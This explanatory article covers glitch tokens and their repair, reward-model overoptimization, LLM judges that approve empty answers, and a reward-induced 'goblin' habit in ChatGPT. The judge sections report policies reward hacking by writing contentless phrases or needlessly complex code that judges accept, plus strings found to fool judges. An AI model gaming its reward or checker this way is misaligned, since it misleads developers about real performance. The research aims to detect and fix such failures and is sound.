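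GPT-5 uses the same family of tokenizer, so the open weights also help people find tokens that GPT-5 handles badly. When a user asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with what appears to be the Malayalam word for "people". It had apparently learned something about the token's meaning but could not reproduce the token. In a test of about 50 strange Chinese tokens, with four attempts at each, GPT-5 identified both the language and the meaning on every attempt for 18 tokens and on no attempt for 19. Claude 4 always answered correctly, so the strings were not too obscure for a language model.

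These tokens don't fit the pattern that Land and Bartolo found in OLMo. About 936 tokens in gpt-oss have very short embeddings, but nearly all of them are reserved tokens or unused bytes. The Chinese and Abkhaz tokens have unusually long embeddings, similar in length to those of common English words, so a search for short embeddings would miss them all. Nobody has established why their embeddings are so long. GPT-5's partial knowledge of these tokens suggests that they occurred a few times in training.

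Other signals in the weights may be better at revealing under-trained tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) analysed the main directions in gpt-oss-120b's output embeddings and identified a known glitch token, the Chinese name of a plant encyclopedia, without running the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the output embeddings of words with the long "s" used in pre-1800 printing formed a very tight cluster. Miyashita reads this as a sign that Google trained the model on many historical documents. The cluster could instead mean that these words were too rare in the training data for the model to learn to distinguish them. Under-trained tokens tend to cluster because they receive the same updates, and Land and Bartolo found many such tokens with the long "s" in Google's earlier Gemma models.

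Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) write in *GlitchPatch* that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but only their evidence for GPT-5 clearly concerns unusual tokens. For Opus 5, they cite the forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, which describes a prompt that ends in "see the below" and a dash. Claude often responds by writing what the user might have said next. The post attributes this to Claude treating the prompt as unfinished, which doesn't require an under-trained token. For GPT-6, they cite a user's bug report about an endless loop of repeated tokens, which could have many other causes. Their own tests are better evidence that the problem persists, because they include recent open models such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4.

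Land and Bartolo warn that under-trained tokens could also help people get around a model's safeguards, because they take it outside its training distribution.

### Why the counts differ so much

Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary as under-trained. Tang and colleagues ask the model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and they classify the token as a glitch if the model fails any one of these tasks. They find far more glitches, between 11.86% and 19.50% of tokens across ten models. The rates for the two models in their pilot study are 17.17% for Llama 3.1 8B and 11.86% for Qwen3.8-27B.

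Both groups tested closely related versions of two models, so it is possible to see how much depends on the test.

| Test | Llama 3 or 3.1, 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo's repetition test | 556 (0.4%) | 53 (0.2%) |
| Tang and colleagues: fails repetition | 11,733 (9.1%) | 3,058 (9.6%) |
| Fails repetition or spelling | 16,579 (12.9%) | 4,400 (13.8%) |
| Fails repetition, spelling or length | 22,026 (17.2%) | 6,240 (19.5%) |

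Spelling and counting account for about half of the glitches. A model can fail at these tasks even with a common token, because it doesn't receive the token's letters and has to learn the spelling from other examples. Tang and colleagues point out that models passed the counting test for at least 80% of their vocabularies, so the failures aren't just a general inability to count. However, this doesn't show that the tokens they failed on were rare in training.

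Even for repetition alone, the two studies' counts differ by a factor of more than 20. Land and Bartolo test only the most suspicious 2% of tokens, but this probably matters little, since a nearly complete test of OLMo found only 16 more. The threshold for passing matters more. A model that gives the right token a probability of 20% and another token 30% passes Land and Bartolo's test but fails the test of Tang and colleagues, who require an exact copy. Land and Bartolo's prompts also show the model many repetitions, while Tang and colleagues ask for one without showing any. Tang and colleagues also include tokens that contain only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo leave out.

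The lower figures are therefore a better estimate of how many tokens a model has barely learned. The higher figures include tokens that cause at least one kind of error, whatever the reason, and a data mismatch probably explains a smaller share of those.

### Repairing tokens without retraining

Deleting the merge rule that creates a bad token gives the model smaller and more familiar pieces, but it can also break other tokens that depend on the same rule. For example, deleting the merge of "o" and "g" to remove "og" would also stop the tokenizer from building "dog". Tang and colleagues found this problem with "rastructure", a glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B that the tokenizer also uses to build "Infrastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer split "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model began to fail on a word it had handled correctly.

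Across the vocabulary, deleting the rules broke more tokens than it fixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fixed 36.82% of glitch tokens but broke 9.73% of normal ones, which are nearly five times as numerous. It therefore fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke 10,300, raising the glitch rate from 17.17% to 18.91%. In Qwen3.8-27B, the rate rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

GlitchPatch, Tang and colleagues' own method, leaves the merge rules unchanged. After the tokenizer runs, GlitchPatch checks the tokens against a list of known glitch tokens and replaces each match with other tokens that spell the same string. They call this local retokenization. It would replace "rastructure" when that token appears on its own, but "Infrastructure" would still reach the model as a single token.

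For each glitch token, GlitchPatch considers replacement sequences of normal tokens from anywhere in the vocabulary, even if they don't follow the original merges. It ranks them by a quick estimate of how reliably the model handles the pieces and tests up to eight in full prompts. It adds the best one to the list only if the model also passes a separate set of prompts. GlitchPatch fixed at least 85% of glitch tokens in three models. When Tang and colleagues instead split every glitch token into the two pieces from its last merge, they fixed between 38% and 44% in the same models.

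Across all ten models, GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens and reduced the mean glitch rate from 14.88% to 2.27%. The best earlier method, which adds a small trained module to the model, fixed 70.73%. GlitchPatch is designed never to replace normal tokens, so none of them started to fail.

Part of this success may arise because splitting a token reveals more of its spelling, which should make spelling and counting easier even for tokens that the model knows well. But GlitchPatch also fixed 82% of the tokens that failed the repetition test, where this advantage should be smaller. Apparently, the models could often handle these strings once they received them in familiar pieces.

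The practical benefit of GlitchPatch depends on how often glitch tokens come up. On prompts that Tang and colleagues built around these tokens, it raised average accuracy in answering questions, copying sentences and completing code from 45.2% to 67.8%. On four standard benchmarks, only 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token. GlitchPatch altered the input for 489 questions, and five answers changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. An ordinary user would rarely notice the repair, but it could matter to a company whose product name is a glitch token.

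GlitchPatch can't repair about 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, mostly single bytes and very short strings, because the vocabulary has no usable alternative spelling for them. Each list of replacements works for only one tokenizer and one version of a model, so the operator has to build a new list after any further training. Building a list for each of the ten models took between about 20 minutes and two hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors.

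## Reward models trained on responses the policy no longer gives

A reward model and the policy it scores can start out well matched and become mismatched during training, unlike a tokenizer and its language model, whose mismatch is fixed once both are trained. Each training step changes the policy but usually not the reward model, so after enough steps the reward model is scoring responses unlike those it was trained on. Its scores keep rising while the responses stop improving or get worse, a failure called reward overoptimization.

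### How a policy leaves its reward model behind

In the usual procedure, which Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward model's training pairs come from the starting policy, π₀, a language model fine-tuned on example responses. The reward model learns to give each response a score R, so that differences in score predict people's choices. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

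P(a beats b | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(x, a) − R(x, b)))

where *x* is the prompt. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives the higher one 88%. If *a* is the response that people preferred, training minimises the average of −log P over all the pairs.

The policy π then learns to maximise

average R(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where *y* is a response that the policy writes and τ sets the strength of a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. The KL divergence measures the drift. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the responses that π now writes, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The best possible policy under this objective is

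π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(R(x, y) / τ)

With τ = 0.5, if one response scores one point more than another, successful training makes the higher-scoring response about seven times as common, relative to the other, as it was before. The policy therefore moves towards high-scoring responses, even if it rarely wrote them at the start.

Best-of-n selection has the same effect without changing the policy's weights. The policy generates *n* responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. With *n* = 1,000, the selected response typically comes from about the top thousandth of possible responses to its prompt. Among the 180,000 responses in 90,000 randomly sampled pairs, only about 180 would rank that high. The reward model therefore has the least training data for the responses that optimisation favours most. A stronger penalty slows the policy's drift, but the policy has to change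 somewhat to learn anything.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are too expensive to collect throughout training, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores.

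The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Using d = √KL as the measure of drift, they fitted the gold score with two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The gold score rises faster at first when α is larger and starts to fall sooner when β is larger. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it still held at up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

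Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the policy could drift further before the gold score fell. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but training on 8,000 different ones did. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same drift. Reinforcement learning drifted much further in KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, so the same amount of drift carries a different risk under each method.

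One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 1,000, the proxy's top answer was a muddled one about a tornado, which scored 0.90 from the proxy and −0.34 from the gold model. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, which scored 0.95 from the proxy and 0.55 from the gold model. Results for single questions are noisier than the averages, but the gold model scored a pothole above a sponge. It also makes mistakes, and the experiment can't show how far its scores depart from what people want.

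### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues treat overoptimization as a case of covariate shift. A reward model of limited size can't reproduce people's preferences perfectly, so training finds the parameters that best fit the responses in its data, which came from the original policy, π₀. Once the policy has changed, different parameters would fit its responses better, and training on more comparisons from π₀ would not find them, however many were added. In statistical terms, the original estimate has become inconsistent. If some setting of the parameters did match people's preferences exactly, unlimited data from π₀ would be enough to find it, because a language model gives every possible response at least a tiny probability.

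Their correction is importance weighting. They multiply each pair's contribution to the training loss by

w = (π(a | x) · π(b | x)) / (π₀(a | x) · π₀(b | x))

so that pairs count for more if the current policy would write them more often. On average, the weighted loss on the old pairs equals the ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy. This requires no new responses or labels.

But a few pairs can get most of the weight. Suppose π₀ writes short responses 90% of the time and long ones 10% of the time, and training changes only this ratio. Of 1,000 labelled pairs, about 810 contain two short responses, 180 contain one of each and 10 contain two long ones.

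| Long responses now | Weight: both short | Weight: one of each | Weight: both long | Weight held by the 10 long pairs | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 2.78 | 25 | 25% | 130 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 1 | 81 | 81% | 15 |

The last column is (Σw)² / Σw², a standard estimate of how many equally weighted pairs would be as informative. In the bottom row, ten pairs determine most of the result, and a labelling mistake in one of them has 81 times the usual effect.

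With real text, the weights become unstable much sooner because the ratios multiply across tokens. If the new policy makes every token of a 100-token response 10% more likely, the whole response becomes about 13,800 times as likely (1.1¹⁰⁰). A pair of such responses would have a weight of about 190 million.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore compress the weights heavily in their language-model experiments. They cap each weight at 10, then raise it to the power 0.001. A pair that has become a million times more likely counts only 1.002 times as much as before, and one that has become a million times less likely counts 0.986 times as much. They also retrain the reward model only once every 100,000 training responses, since doing so after every policy update would take too much computation. Each time they retrain it, they change the drift penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead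 of from π₀.

As in the OpenAI study, a larger reward model judged responses in place of people. The table shows how often it preferred the trained policy's response to a reference response. The standard method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, except for Pythia 6.9B, where it was a related algorithm.

| Task | Policy | Standard method | With correction |
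|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The full method clearly helps with summaries, but it is less clear that the weights are the reason. In a single-run comparison, PPO scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Changing only the reference point of the drift penalty gave 67.5%, about two-thirds of the gain. The remaining four points are not much more than the variation between repeated runs. No reported comparison uses a reward model retrained with equal weights, so even those four points might not come from the weights.

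Better evidence for the theory comes from a toy problem in which each "response" is a point on a plane. Ackermann and colleagues left the weights uncompressed in this experiment. The original reward model became less accurate as the policy changed, and training stalled. With reweighting, the policy came close to the best possible one in three rounds.

The method also requires the probability π₀ gave each response in the training data. A developer can compute this if it sampled the responses from its own model. But many published collections mix responses from several models, and a response written by a person has no such probability.

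### Reward models from another lineage

A developer who adopts someone else's reward model may have a mismatch before training begins. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The first experiment used 113 reward models for best-of-n selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard tests, and each reward model picked one. The reward models' average results correlated at 0.87 with their benchmark scores, so the benchmark is a good guide for best-of-n selection.

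It was a much poorer guide for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model using PPO with each of 17 reward models. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version trained with DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
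|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Other lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

"Same lineage" means that the reward model started from a Tulu model. The three reward models from another lineage started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and the best results in best-of-n selection, but PPO with them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. The responses in the best-of-n test came from the same Tulu model that PPO started from, so the Llama-based reward models could evidently judge that model's responses. This suggests that the problem began once training had changed the policy.

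The reward models' own training data can't explain the whole lineage effect. One Llama-based model was trained on the same preference pairs as six of the Tulu-based ones, yet the policy scored only 56.4 with it and at least 59.5 with each of those six. The difference must come from the models' earlier training, so this is a data mismatch only in a broad sense. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on. A Llama-based reward model might therefore pull a Tulu policy towards Llama's style, but they did not test whether this causes the lower score.

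The effect of different prompts looks more like an ordinary data mismatch. Two Tulu-based reward models were trained only on Skywork, a collection of pairs, while PPO used prompts from the Tulu collection. But Skywork also has different responses and labels from the Tulu collection and is less than a third the size, so the prompts may not be the only cause.

The design also included only one starting policy and only five mismatched reward models. All 17 reward models used the same tokenizer as the policy. Both lineages descend from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the results don't show what would happen with unrelated models. The most useful missing test is the reverse one, with a Llama Instruct policy. If lineage is the cause, the Llama-based reward models should do better there. If they don't, they may be poor at training any policy, like Razin and colleagues' perfect ranker.

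Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished one. The reward model and the policy then share a lineage, but they may also share blind spots.

### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to collect fresh labels on the policy's current responses and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their fitted curve. If a developer divides a total drift of *d* into *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

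β · d · log k

Going from one round to four adds about 1.4 · β · d, and going from four to sixteen adds the same amount. The estimate assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances can be summed across rounds. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. A drawback is the cost of the labels.

The drift penalty uses far fewer resources, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score at a given amount of drift was the same with or without the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping training sooner. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Ackermann and colleagues improved PPO's results by tuning the penalty's strength, but their full method worked better.

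How much drift to allow should depend on the amount of preference data, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their mathematical model, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, *K* the permitted KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons and *p* the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit holds however cleverly the developer uses the comparisons. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise this limit and risks overoptimization. The logarithm grows slowly. A hundred times as many comparisons would justify only about 4.6 more units of KL, which in best-of-n corresponds to choosing from about a hundred times as many responses.

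Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on the number of comparisons, *M*, by training small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of them. The best gold score closely followed the square root of log *M* (R² = 0.992 for the smallest reward model), although log *M* itself fitted almost as well (0.990) and a straight line fitted far worse (0.571). The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses but did not train a policy, so it remains unclear whether the rule gives the right drift limit for reinforcement learning.

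An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same response. If their scores disagree, the response may be unlike their training data, and the developer can reduce the reward for that response. Ackermann and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles improved results, but point out that ensembles don't directly address the change in the policy's responses. If all the models were trained on the same pairs, they may make the same mistake on an unfamiliar response, and their agreement would then be misleading.

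A newer approach, from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes a response. In the deeper layers, these states were more similar for two responses with the same human label than for two with different labels, so they contain some information about quality. After each policy update, the researchers retrain only the small component that reads the hidden states and the layer that produces the score, which takes little computation. They report that this method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, by 5.2% to 8.0% over the same reinforcement learning algorithm alone. The gain on summaries was 6.3%.

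However, the new training pairs contain no new human judgements. Huang and colleagues label the response that the reward model scored highest in each group as the winner and the one it scored lowest as the loser. If the reward model overrates a bad response, training on these pairs can reinforce the mistake. Of these remedies, only new human labels provide new evidence about what people think of the policy's current responses.

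### Harmless errors, and failures that better-matched data would not prevent

How much harm a reward error does depends on which responses it affects. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) explain why in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*. The optimised policy depends on the exponential of the reward, so errors matter most for responses with high scores. A small average error on the starting policy's responses therefore doesn't guarantee a good final policy. Their proofs concern a small two-layer network with random numerical inputs, but the same formula linking reward to the optimised policy also describes the best policy for a language model.

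Suppose 1% of the starting policy's responses are bad, with a true reward of −2, and the rest have a reward of 0. One reward model overrates the bad responses by five points, scoring them +3, and another underrates them by five points, scoring them −7. Their average errors on the starting policy's responses are the same size. With τ = 0.5, training against the first reward model increases the share of bad responses from 1% to about 80%, while training against the second nearly eliminates them. The second error is even slightly helpful, because it removes bad responses more thoroughly than the correct score would.

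*RewardBench 2* also suggests that many errors don't matter. The nine matched reward models had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them finished within 1.2 points of each other. Developers can't rely on this, though, because optimisation makes overrated responses more common and so tends to expose the harmful errors. An error that is harmless for one policy may also matter for another that writes the affected responses more often.

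Some overoptimization would happen even if the reward model had learned from exactly the right kind of responses. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy score that equals the true reward *X* plus independent random noise *Z*. If both follow bell curves with a mean of zero, the expected true reward of a response with proxy score *s* is

s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, only half of any apparent gain is real, because choosing the highest score partly selects for noise that happened to raise it. This kind of error inflates the proxy's scores but can't by itself make the true reward fall, because the formula always rises with *s*.

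Gao and colleagues therefore expect that most of the fall comes from responses outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. In other experiments, they saw policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. But they did not isolate this cause, and they note that noise with a different distribution could also make the true reward fall. Data mismatch is still the most likely explanation for the decline, and noise explains much of the earlier gap between the proxy and gold scores.

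Labels can also be wrong about what people want, and matching the training data more closely to the policy's responses doesn't fix that. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robot hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. New labels from people watching from the same angle would probably have contained the same mistake.

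## A judge that rewarded empty answers

When a question has a known answer, a developer can reward the policy for reaching it, without collecting anyone's preferences. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A checker gives each response a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest checker is a fixed program, but it may reject "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. Some developers therefore use a language model, called the judge, as the checker. The judge reads the question, the response and the reference answer, and replies YES or NO.

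The judge is given the right answer, which makes its task look easy. The wrong answers in its training data are probably mostly real attempts at the question, but a policy in training can also produce degenerate outputs, which contain no attempt at all, such as an empty response or a single colon. If the judge rarely or never saw such outputs marked as wrong, its training data has a coverage gap.

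### The policy that stopped answering

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy learned to give empty answers. The policy was Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, the judge was the much larger Qwen2.5 72B, and the training set was 30,000 questions from a public collection. When the trained policy was tested on 5,000 other questions, its whole response was "Thought Process:" for 94.26% of them and "Let's solve this problem step by step." for another 3%. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

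A simplified calculation shows why training would lead there. Suppose the policy writes the empty phrase with probability *p* and otherwise makes a real attempt. The judge approves the phrase with probability *q* and an attempt with probability *a*. A basic training step then changes the log-odds of the phrase by

η · p · (1 − p) · (q − a)

where η is the learning rate. The phrase spreads whenever the judge approves it more often than it approves real attempts. With *q* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.6, the step is about 250 times as large when half of the responses are the phrase as when one in a thousand is, so a collapse can look sudden even if it began slowly.

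Experiments that Gupta and Joshi survey fit this account. In one set of arithmetic tasks, researchers built in an error that rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python", and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the error. The policy did not exploit an error that worked only half the time, because the gain was too small. Random errors do much less damage. In another study, a policy trained with the wrong reward on 40% of its questions still reached 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. A judge's overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of the danger, which depends on whether the policy can find an error and repeat it.

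### Ten empty answers and ten judges

To find out how common the problem was, Zhao and colleagues chose ten responses with no content: a blank, a full stop, a comma, a colon, the two phrases above, and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as the entire answer to every question in five datasets, three of them mathematical. Any YES was a false positive, since the judge had accepted a wrong answer.

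The table gives each judge's average false-positive rate and its highest rate for any combination of response and dataset. For comparison, the second column shows each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary right and wrong answers.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Average false positives | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
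| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 80.2% | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are models trained specifically to judge answers. The rest are general-purpose models, all now old.

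Measuring accuracy on ordinary answers would not have revealed the problem. Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate on those, but one approved empty answers more than four times as often as the other. Blocking the ten responses wouldn't solve the problem, because similar sentences also work. Zhao and colleagues searched a large body of text for such sentences and found that GPT-4o approved "Let's do this step by step." as an answer to half of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

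### Missing examples or a different task

Missing training examples may not have caused all of this. The general-purpose judges had instructions to reply NO if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, which in a sense covered empty answers. Nobody outside the companies that trained these models knows how many empty answers the training data contained.

Zhao and colleagues suggest another cause of the large models' false positives. A large model may solve the question itself and then compare the reference answer with its own result, ignoring the response. They had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this. To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. Qwen2.5 72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a harder set. On NaturalReasoning, a dataset of general reasoning questions,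 it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

The explanation works less well for Llama 3 70B, which approved 89.1% of empty answers to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The model probably could not solve most of those problems, so if it had compared its own wrong results with the reference answers, it should have output NO. A general bias towards YES would explain the approvals better.

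Asking the judge to reason before its verdict did not reliably fix the problem. With written reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5 72B's average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

The main evidence for a coverage gap comes from the specialised judges. Multi-sub RM was trained from Qwen2.5 7B on responses labelled with verdicts, and its false-positive rate was 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the original model. Its prompt was also different, so the training may not explain the whole reduction.

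### Adding the missing negatives

To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues added empty answers to the training data. They started with the 160,000 examples used to train Multi-sub RM, in which a small Qwen model had written the responses and Qwen2.5 72B had judged them. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, typically something like "we start by understanding the relationship between multiples and factors." They labelled all 20,000 NO and trained two judges, Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B, on the combined data.

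The two Master-RMs had average false-positive rates of 0.1% and 0.8%, and worst cases of 2.9% and 5.4%. On ordinary answers, the smaller model was 94.5% accurate and the larger was 95.2% accurate, about the same as Multi-sub RM. None of the ten test responses was in the training data, so the judges had learned something more general than a list of phrases.

But Multi-sub RM, which was trained without the new examples, already showed most of the improvement over an ordinary Qwen model. Nearly all its remaining errors were on NaturalReasoning, where its error rate was 5.2%. One Master-RM reduced this rate to 0.7%, and the other only to 3.6%.

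Later tests suggest that the new examples mainly fixed the failures that Zhao and colleagues had found. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) collected many more short strings that general-purpose judges approve and tried them on the specialised ones. Across four datasets, at least one string got past Master-RM on about 2% to 10% of questions, and past Multi-sub RM on about 2% to 11%. Master-RM's rate with the ten original responses had been almost zero. This is a harsh measure because it counts a question if any string in a large collection succeeds. When Li and colleagues appended the strings to a real but wrong solution, neither judge accepted any.

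All of these tests used fixed responses. Gupta and Joshi point out that Zhao and colleagues never used Master-RM as the reward in a training run, where the policy would search for responses that Master-RM scores highly.

### What happens when a policy does the searching

Li and colleagues did run that kind of test, with a newer judge, Qwen3 30B, and a very small policy of 0.5 billion parameters. They trained the policy ten times on MATH problems and ten times on GSM8K, without showing it any of their strings. They counted a run as collapsed if at least 200 of its 8,000 responses were false positives. Five of the MATH runs and three of the GSM8K runs collapsed. In 88% of the false positives, the policy had written nothing.

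They then fine-tuned the judge on the strings they had collected, along with ordinary wrong answers, and repeated the runs, none of which collapsed. Across the 20 runs, the judge approved 74 empty responses, down from 11,594, although the collection of strings had not focused on empty responses. The policy's true accuracy on MATH was also higher, at 19.0% instead of 15.4%. This is better evidence for a coverage gap than the Master-RM results, because changing the judge's training data changed what the policy learned to do. It still doesn't prove that missing examples were the original cause, since training can suppress a behaviour regardless of what caused it.

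The method did not protect every judge. When Li and colleagues tested a hardened Omni-Judge on new strings, it still accepted about 12% of them. General-Verifier had looked like the safest of the specialised judges in their fixed tests, with false-positive rates below 4%, but it did worst as a reward, and all five runs with it collapsed. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the judge generated one and approved it. A larger policy of 7 billion parameters, paired with the unhardened Qwen3 judge, actually solved more problems and exploited the judge less, but each of its three runs still produced between 96 and 191 false positives.

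A policy can also get a wrong answer past a judge by making it elaborate. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent in training learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to approve wrong results. Once its developers noticed this, they added a check on the style of the output, and the problem went away.

Newer judges resist some manipulation. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on responses that contained a planted note to the grader. Claude Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because it treated the note as a sign of a bad answer, while the small Qwen3.5 4B was far more vulnerable. An empty answer contains no planted note, so this resistance may not help a judge reject one.

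Training a judge on more examples of empty answers would help little if the judge has no reference answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 policies on GSM8K against judges without reference answers. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. The policy's wrong answers were plausible, a kind already familiar to judges, and stronger judges did not close the gap between pass rate and accuracy.

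### Goblins in ChatGPT

A reward can also spread an unwanted habit even when there is no input that the reward model failed to learn. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

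The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained this personality with a separate reward signal meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets staff checked, the signal tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same task.

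OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. But the same weights produce every personality's responses, and creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. Later training then reinforced the habit. OpenAI reuses some of its models' responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Each model could therefore learn the habit from its predecessor's responses, even after the original reward was gone. OpenAI presents this as the explanation its evidence suggests. It reports no experiment that retrained a model without the reward or without the reused examples, so how much each contributed is unknown.

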